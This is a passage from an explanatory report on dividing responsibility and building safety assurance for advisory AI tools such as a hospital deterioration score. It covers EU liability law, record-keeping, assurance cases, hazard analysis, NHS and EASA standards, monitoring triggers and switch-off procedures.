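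Under the most important provision for advisory tools, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a court found the score defective, the maker couldn't reduce the man's compensation by pointing out that the doctor should have counted his breaths. The maker might be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but only in a separate dispute. The discretion argument is therefore much less useful to the maker as a defence against the patient.

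The directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Many people harmed by advisory tools still couldn't use these rules. The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. They don't cover purely financial losses, such as six weeks without benefits, or discrimination by itself. Information is also not a product under the directive. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union, applying the old directive, held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column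 told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The maker of a program that displays guidelines might try a similar argument about a mistake in the text, but the argument would be much harder to make for a risk score, which the software calculates from a patient's data.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive wouldn't have helped much with advisory tools, because it excluded cases in which a system only gave advice and a person made the decision, on the reasoning that such harm can be traced to the person. As Wilson and colleagues point out, this exclusion would have rewarded companies for describing a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

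### What a record has to contain

An investigator can divide responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct what each party did. The note on the man with sepsis reads "stable, continue" and doesn't mention the score, so from that note alone the doctor looks like the only person involved.

| What the record contains | What it helps to settle | The ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and display settings on the day | Whether the maker or the hospital made a particular choice | A threshold of 60, with lower scores hidden |
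| Inputs as the software received them, with their source and time | Whether the data or the model was at fault | A breathing rate of 16, copied from the previous round |
| Exactly what the user saw, including a blank space | Whether she could have noticed a problem | No score and no trend |
| Her own view, if she recorded one before seeing the advice | What she contributed independently | None |
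| The decision, with reasons for accepting the advice as well as for rejecting it | Whether she examined the advice or adopted it | "Stable, continue" |
| Her workload and the other information she could consult | Whether checking was realistic | Thirty patients, each of whom she could have examined |
| Who chose the tool and the evidence they had | Whether the organisation made reasonable inquiries | The hospital's tests, if it did any |

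In the humanities case, McMahon could reconstruct most of this because DOGE had kept the prompt, the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers. She thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the wording of the repeated question that its users wanted reasons to call grants DEI. A language model's user helps shape its advice, so a record of the answer without the question would misrepresent what each contributed.

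Justice Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to explain on the record how relevant the risk tool was to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses were. A court of appeal could check such an explanation. It is hard to check whether a judge was "considering" a score, which Chief Justice Roggensack thought lawful in the same case, or "relying" on it, which she thought unlawful. Judges might paste in the same explanation every time, but this would be harder if they had to name something about the particular defendant that the score did or didn't take into account.

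Software can record most of the items in the table automatically, but somebody has to keep the records long enough. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the maker can remain liable for ten years after the product went on sale. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and still have no logs to produce as evidence when a patient sued under the directive.

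Detailed records can also make the user's position worse. A log might show that the doctor looked at the ward screen for two seconds, and a lawyer could present that as carelessness without mentioning the other 29 patients. Staff who expect this may write defensively or stop reporting mistakes. Ryan and colleagues point to safety engineering's idea of a "just culture", in which people can report incidents without fear of blame. A hospital that logs what its doctors do should log its own choices about staffing and settings just as carefully.

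No log can show what the user would have decided without the advice. The nearest substitute is for the user to record a view before seeing the advice. That would take too long for every patient on a ward, but it is realistic for a decision as slow and serious as a prison sentence. The judge who sentenced Loomis could have written down a provisional sentence before he looked at the COMPAS scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin could then have compared it with the sentence he imposed, instead of relying on his word that the scores had made no difference.

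## Building an assurance case for an advisory tool

After an error, an investigator can use a log to work out who could have caught it. The people who write an assurance case have to work this out before anyone uses the tool, and for an advisory tool their argument has to cover the software and its user together.

An assurance case can be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A hospital could make the same mistake by assuming from the start that its doctors are competent. One protection is to write beside each claim, before collecting any evidence, the finding that would make the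 hospital abandon it.

### A sample case for the deterioration score

The top claim might be that, on this hospital's adult surgical wards, doctors with the score treat more deteriorating patients in time than doctors without it, and without a harmful rise in unnecessary treatment. The claim would hold only where nurses take fresh observations at least every four hours and no doctor has more than thirty patients. The best evidence would come from turning on the score one ward at a time, in random order. The claim fails if doctors on the wards with the score treat no more of these patients in time.

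Four sub-claims support it. The thresholds are invented, and a real hospital would set them based on how much harm it was willing to accept.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice.** The score flags at least 80% of patients who would deteriorate without treatment, early enough to act. | Three months of silent running, with results for each main patient group and a count of copied observations | Sensitivity below 70% in any large group, or copied breathing rates in more than 5% of records |
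| **Detection.** Doctors using the score notice at least 30% of the deteriorating patients it misses. | Bedside audits and simulated patients | Results that leave a much lower rate plausible |
| **Time and authority.** Doctors can examine every flagged patient within half an hour, and can treat an unflagged patient without asking permission. | Timed shifts, including nights, and interviews about recent overrides | Doctors run out of time on ordinary shifts, or managers question only decisions that depart from the score |
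| **Monitoring.** The hospital would notice a serious fault within a month and could switch off the score the same day. | A rehearsal in which someone plants a fault in a test copy | Nobody notices the fault, or nobody on duty knows how to switch off the score |

All four sub-claims could be true of a score that doesn't help patients, so they can't replace the comparison between wards. They are still useful because a trial's average result doesn't reveal what it depended on. If the hospital later gives each doctor forty patients, the row on time and authority shows which evidence is out of date.

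A written policy is poor evidence that staff have the authority to override the score, because they may still fear blame for doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the British exam regulator's algorithm of 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. The hospital would learn more by asking doctors about the last time they overrode the score, and how their managers reacted, than by reading its policy.

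Authority isn't enough either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A doctor at the end of a night shift may be too tired to have that control over her actions, so evidence from day shifts alone isn't sufficient.

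### How much credit to take for the doctor

Safety engineers "take credit" for a safeguard when they count on it to reduce a risk. The hospital should take credit for the doctor as a safeguard only as far as someone has measured how often she catches this score's errors while using it.

Suppose again that 125 of 1,000 surgical patients would deteriorate without treatment, and that the score flags 100 of them and misses 25. Doctors without the score treat 95 of the 125 in time. Doctors with it treat 90 of the 100 flagged patients in time, so whether they do better overall depends on how many of the 25 missed patients they also treat in time. In a test, doctors with the score catch 12 of 40 patients it missed, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%.

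| Share of the 25 missed patients whom doctors catch | Treated in time with the score | Difference from the 95 treated without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, assumed because the doctors are competent | 110 | 15 more |
| 30%, the measured rate | 97.5 | 2.5 more |
| 18%, the low end of the interval | 94.5 | 0.5 fewer |
| 0%, if nobody has measured it | 90 | 5 fewer |

A hospital that assumed 80% would expect the score to help 15 patients in every thousand, but the measured figures don't show that it helps anyone. The 95 and the 90 are also estimates, so the uncertainty is wider still. The hospital could improve the score's sensitivity or use the ward-by-ward comparison to find out whether the score helps, but it shouldn't treat confidence in its staff as a substitute for that evidence.

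The zero in the last row is a starting point, which the hospital can replace as soon as it has a measurement. It may look harsh, since no doctor misses everything that the software misses. EDPS supports a similar starting point, proposing that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

Measuring detection on a ward takes a lot of work. A second clinician who can't see the score could examine a random selection of unflagged patients just after the doctor's round, and tell the doctor at once about anyone she had missed. If the score flags 200 patients in 1,000, the 25 missed patients are among the other 800, so the second clinician would need to examine about 1,280 people to find 40 missed patients. That would take more than a hundred hours at five minutes each. Simulated patients take less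 work, but doctors who know they are in a test may be more alert. A hospital could use simulation for most of its cases and a smaller bedside audit to check whether the simulated rate is believable.

### What could go wrong with each output

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. For each kind of output an advisory tool produces, analysts ask what the user would do next and what would stop any resulting harm.

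| Output | Example | What the doctor would probably do | What could stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, too low | A copied breathing rate produces 48 instead of 67 | See other patients first | Software that asks the nurse to confirm a repeated reading |
| Wrong, too high | A mistyped pulse produces 80 | Examine the patient, and perhaps start antibiotics | Taking the pulse again at the bedside |
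| Late | Blood results arrive three hours after the patient gets worse | Treat him too late | A time limit on old data, and a clock showing the last update |
| Missing | A network fault stops the score, and no names turn red | Assume the ward is stable | A screen that goes visibly blank, and a call to the nurse in charge |
| Right but misread | The doctor takes a score of 62 to mean a 62% chance of sepsis | Treat for sepsis and overlook internal bleeding | A plainer label, tested on doctors who haven't seen the screen before |

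The doctor is much more likely to catch a falsely high score than one that is falsely low, late or missing, because an alert brings her to the bedside and she has less reason to go there without one. If an analyst writes "the doctor will notice" in the last column, a colleague should ask what would make her look. Nurses and doctors need to take part in the analysis, since a developer may not know that busy nurses copy readings forward.

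#### Responsibility models

Ryan and colleagues add the people behind the tool to this kind of analysis. They draw a diagram linking each person, organisation and AI system to their tasks and the data or documents they use. They then redraw it, marking failures with guidewords that engineers already use in hazard studies, such as "late", "missing" or "opposite". Only a person or company can be answerable for a failure, although software can help cause it.

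Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a decision aid for type 2 diabetes that predicts whether a patient's risk of a complication, such as a heart attack within six months, is high or low. The training records included about twenty patients from less deprived backgrounds for every one from a more deprived background, and about 15% of values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with 5% for the others. The diagram showed that nobody was responsible for collecting data to train an AI, because clinic staff had been keeping ordinary patient records. Ryan and colleagues therefore gave the developer a new task, to compensate for the gaps by estimating missing values and to disclose any remaining risk.

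Without that step, the clinician would have had to answer for wrong predictions that began in the training data. Ryan and colleagues think the model also gives her grounds to question predictions for deprived patients. That may help her defend a decision, but it doesn't help her tell which of those predictions are wrong, so a hospital shouldn't count it as a way of detecting errors. They haven't yet tried the method on a real safety case. The method takes little more than a few meetings, and it is a sensible way to find jobs that everyone assumes somebody else is doing.

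### Safety tests of the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, first described in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It learned from past records by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices to earn a higher reward, here linked to patients' survival. A system trained this way might recommend a dangerous treatment that doctors rarely tried.

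In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor and colleagues tested whether the AI Clinician recommended hazardous doses. They defined four hazards in treating sepsis and counted how often the system and the doctors had chosen a hazardous dose for the same past patients. The AI Clinician did so less often for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage hazardous doses and retrained the system, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance. Imperial College London, where the researchers work, presents the project as an example for developers of other clinical AI.

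These results support only a claim about the advice, because no doctor in the study saw a recommendation. The scenarios are limited to dangers that experts had thought of. The doctors may also have had good reasons, missing from the records, for some "hazardous" doses, which would bias the comparison in the software's favour.

The group later put doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin patient, an experimenter playing the nurse, and a screen that showed safe or unsafe recommendations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues report that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. This kind of measurement would justify counting the user as a safeguard in the assurance case.

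It is also a favourable one, because the doctors had planned a treatment before they saw the advice, and a dose bad enough for researchers to label unsafe in advance is easier to spot than one that is slightly wrong. If the same rates held for a system that gave 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, doctors would reject about 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Rejecting a safe dose does no harm if the doctor's own choice is equally good, but doctors who reject about 30 safe recommendations for every unsafe one get little benefit from the system.

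### Design measures and what they cost

The simplest way to protect the user's independent view is to record it before the software shows its advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who had to enter a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Entering the answer didn't noticeably lengthen the task. The measure therefore suits a tool that is no better than its users. It could do harm with a much better tool, as it may have done with the dermatologists who kept most of their wrong answers. A ward doctor could save it for the few patients she finds most puzzling.

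Prompts that force reflection have a similar aim. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people online to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to ask for the advice, some had to make their own decision first, and some had to wait for the advice to appear. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people given ordinary explanations, though many still followed it. They gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. The participants weren't professionals, and the effect could fade once waiting becomes routine. The added time is easier to predict, since a 30-second pause for each of 30 patients adds 15 minutes to a round.

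Explanations have a mixed record, and it is no better when the AI is systematically wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, which were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Similarly, eye-tracking in the AI Clinician simulations showed that doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no longer at the explanations beside them.

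EDPS recommends that systems display confidence scores to help people judge each output. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that participants followed an AI more when its confidence score was high and less when it was low. Their overall accuracy didn't improve, probably because they had little knowledge of their own to add when the score was low. A ward doctor might do better because she can examine the patient. But confidence scores, like warnings about missing data, wouldn't have revealed the copied breathing rate.

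Software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied people sorting wildlife photographs with an AI that left difficult ones to them. People were more accurate when the AI notified them that it was leaving the decision to them but hid its own guess. The deterioration score could similarly display "no score: count breaths" instead of a number whenever the observations are too old. The message must look very different from a low score, and nurses need time to respond to it. If it appeared for one patient in five, a doctor with thirty patients would have six without a score.

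Planted test cases both measure and train vigilance. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and, right after the screener responds, display a message that the image was a test. In process control, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen a decision aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly later, although their experiment had only 24 participants. Planting a false score for a real patient would be dangerous, so ward doctors need simulated patients, and working on these takes time away from real patients.

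Asking people to check everything is a poor approach. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, which is a better use of limited time, provided the hospital knows where its tool is weak. The workshops collected opinions about design and didn't measure how many errors people found.

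### Clinical-safety standards in the NHS

England's health service already asks for much of this paperwork. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that install and use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the expected evidence as a risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log. The standards cover clinical decision support in general, including tools that aren't medical devices.

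This division of work suits advisory tools because the maker can supply evidence about the advice, but only the hospital knows how many patients each doctor has. The hospital can easily reintroduce the discretion argument in its hazard log by listing "Clinician will use professional judgement" as a safeguard. It should either attach a measured detection rate to that entry or take no credit for it.

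The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. On its consultation page, NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but the legal duty is only to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since changed the law. Since July 2025, new information standards can carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. Its public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

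NHS England had already held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They also found gaps on AI and weak provisions for monitoring after installation, and thought existing ways of enforcing compliance were insufficient.

On 10 September 2026 Britain's medicines and devices regulator published an independent commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission concluded that regulators had largely designed current approaches for products that change little and are easy to assess at one point in time, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, including authorising products in stages and monitoring them more closely after release, according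 to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Until new rules implement the recommendations, hospitals have to work with the 2018 standards.

### EASA's guidance on AI that assists pilots

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), classifies AI by its relationship to the user. Level 1 software helps a pilot gather information, analyse it or make decisions. Level 2 systems take some decisions or actions themselves under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Most advisory tools in a cockpit would be Level 1.

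EASA says that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the system will handle alerts, explanations, overrides and training. A hospital could ask the maker of a deterioration score the same questions.

Under EASA's proposal for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work, a tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is stricter than the discretion argument, because a doctor who is merely free to disagree with a score hasn't verified it in the way that an engineer who recalculates every figure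 has.

Little of this is binding yet. EASA published guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. In June 2026 it proposed a new issue that would extend the guidance to Level 3, and comments were open until 12 August. Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, set general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular areas of aviation.

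### What to monitor and who can switch off the tool

The hospital's case depends on conditions that can change after the score goes live. For each condition, the hospital needs something to count and a level at which somebody has to act. These levels are again invented.

| What to count | What triggers a review |
|---|---|
| Breathing rates copied from the previous round, confirmed by spot checks | More than 5% of records |
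| Patients who deteriorate without an alert | 12 or more in a month |
| Time from alert to examination | More than half an hour for one alert in ten |
| Missed patients whom doctors catch, from audits and simulations | A rate below the one used in the case |
| Changes to the software, threshold, screen, staffing or mix of patients | Any change that the evidence doesn't cover |
| Serious harm in which the score may have played a part | One case |

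The agreement rate isn't on the list because, as the two invented hospitals showed, a good tool and a bad one can have the same rate.

A trigger that is too sensitive wastes people's time, and they soon learn to ignore it. If the hospital treats 250 surgical patients a month and 25 in 1,000 deteriorate without an alert, it should expect about six such patients a month. A trigger set at 12 would go off by chance about once every three years. If the true rate doubled, the trigger would have roughly a 60% chance of going off in any one month, and more than an 80% chance within two. A hospital with only 50 surgical patients a month would take much longer to notice the same change, so it would do better to pool its figures with other hospitals that use the score.

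Someone has to be responsible for each count. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs as they appear, oversight of the whole system over time, and oversight of compliance with rules and contracts. They stress that organisations must assign these jobs explicitly. On the ward, the doctor can disregard a score for one patient, while the clinical safety officer should watch trends across hundreds of patients and order reviews. A compliance officer can check that the reviews happen and that the maker provides what it promised in its contract.

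Stopping the score should be easier than restarting it. A senior nurse or duty manager should be able to switch it off at any hour without permission from the maker or the hospital's executives. Restarting it should require the safety officer and a senior surgeon to agree that they have found and fixed the fault. The hospital should also tell the maker about the fault, because other hospitals may have it too.

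Switching off the score is risky if staff have come to depend on it. If a hospital raised each doctor's load from twenty patients to thirty when it installed the score, it can't expect doctors to manage thirty without it. The hospital should rehearse a withdrawal plan that names the extra staff and the manual checks they would do. If there are no extra staff, the sub-claim about monitoring is false, even if the data are good.

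Some of these conditions concern people's behaviour, which can change without any fault in the tool or update to it. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes that developers and evaluators write down the assumptions about users on which a safety case depends, test those assumptions against a range of scenarios, and repeat the exercise on a schedule and when warning signs appear. On the ward, a warning sign might be a new doctor remarking that she only visits patients whose names appear in red.

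### How much assurance is enough

Few hospitals could do all this for every tool. A large hospital may use dozens of pieces of advisory software. If each one needed simulated patients and a hundred hours of bedside audits, the hospital would switch off useful low-risk tools, and working without them has dangers too. Such requirements would also favour big companies, because a small developer may be unable to pay for the studies.

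The objection is valid but limited, and supporters of stronger oversight largely accept it. EASA wants the effort to match both the tool's risk and how much people rely on it. The NHS focus groups widely supported a tiered approach. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, says that decision support mediated by clinicians is generally seen as lower risk than fully autonomous systems, but that relying solely on clinicians' oversight is inadequate. It would therefore be a mistake to put all advisory tools in a lower tier, because some are harmless but others, like the deterioration score, can contribute to a death within hours.

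A quick first test can separate them. The hospital imagines a user who follows every recommendation and never looks for anything the tool hasn't mentioned. If the results would still be acceptable, the hospital doesn't need to rely on the user's judgement in its assurance case, or to measure it. A vaccination reminder that is wrong for 20 patients in 1,000 passes easily if the worst result is a wasted phone call. It might fail if nurses gave the vaccine without checking for allergies.

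| Kind of tool | Example | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves a source that the user reads anyway | Guideline search | A short statement of its purpose and limits, checks that the content is current, and a way to report errors |
| Passes the imagined-user test | Vaccination reminders | The above, a one-page hazard analysis, and an occasional sample of outputs |
| Fails the test, but harm is slow or reversible | A ten-year heart-risk score | Silent running, results by patient group, and a comparison of decisions with and without the tool |
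| Fails the test, and serious harm could follow before anyone notices | The deterioration score | The full case, with measured detection, a staged introduction and rehearsed withdrawal |

Hospitals can also share the work. A maker could run one good study of how often doctors catch the tool's errors and give the results to every customer. A hospital with similar staffing would then need only a small local check, while one with twice as many patients per doctor would need more. If the maker hasn't done such a study or won't share it, the hospital can still buy the tool, but its safety case should not rely on doctors to catch the tool's errors.

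Makers and buyers both save money by choosing a low tier, so someone without a stake in the purchase, such as the clinical safety officer, should approve the choice and review it when people start to use the tool differently. For example, a guideline search belongs in the first row only as long as doctors open the guideline. If the supplier adds a one-line answer at the top of the screen and doctors stop reading further, the software now recommends treatment, and the hospital needs to run the imagined-user test again.
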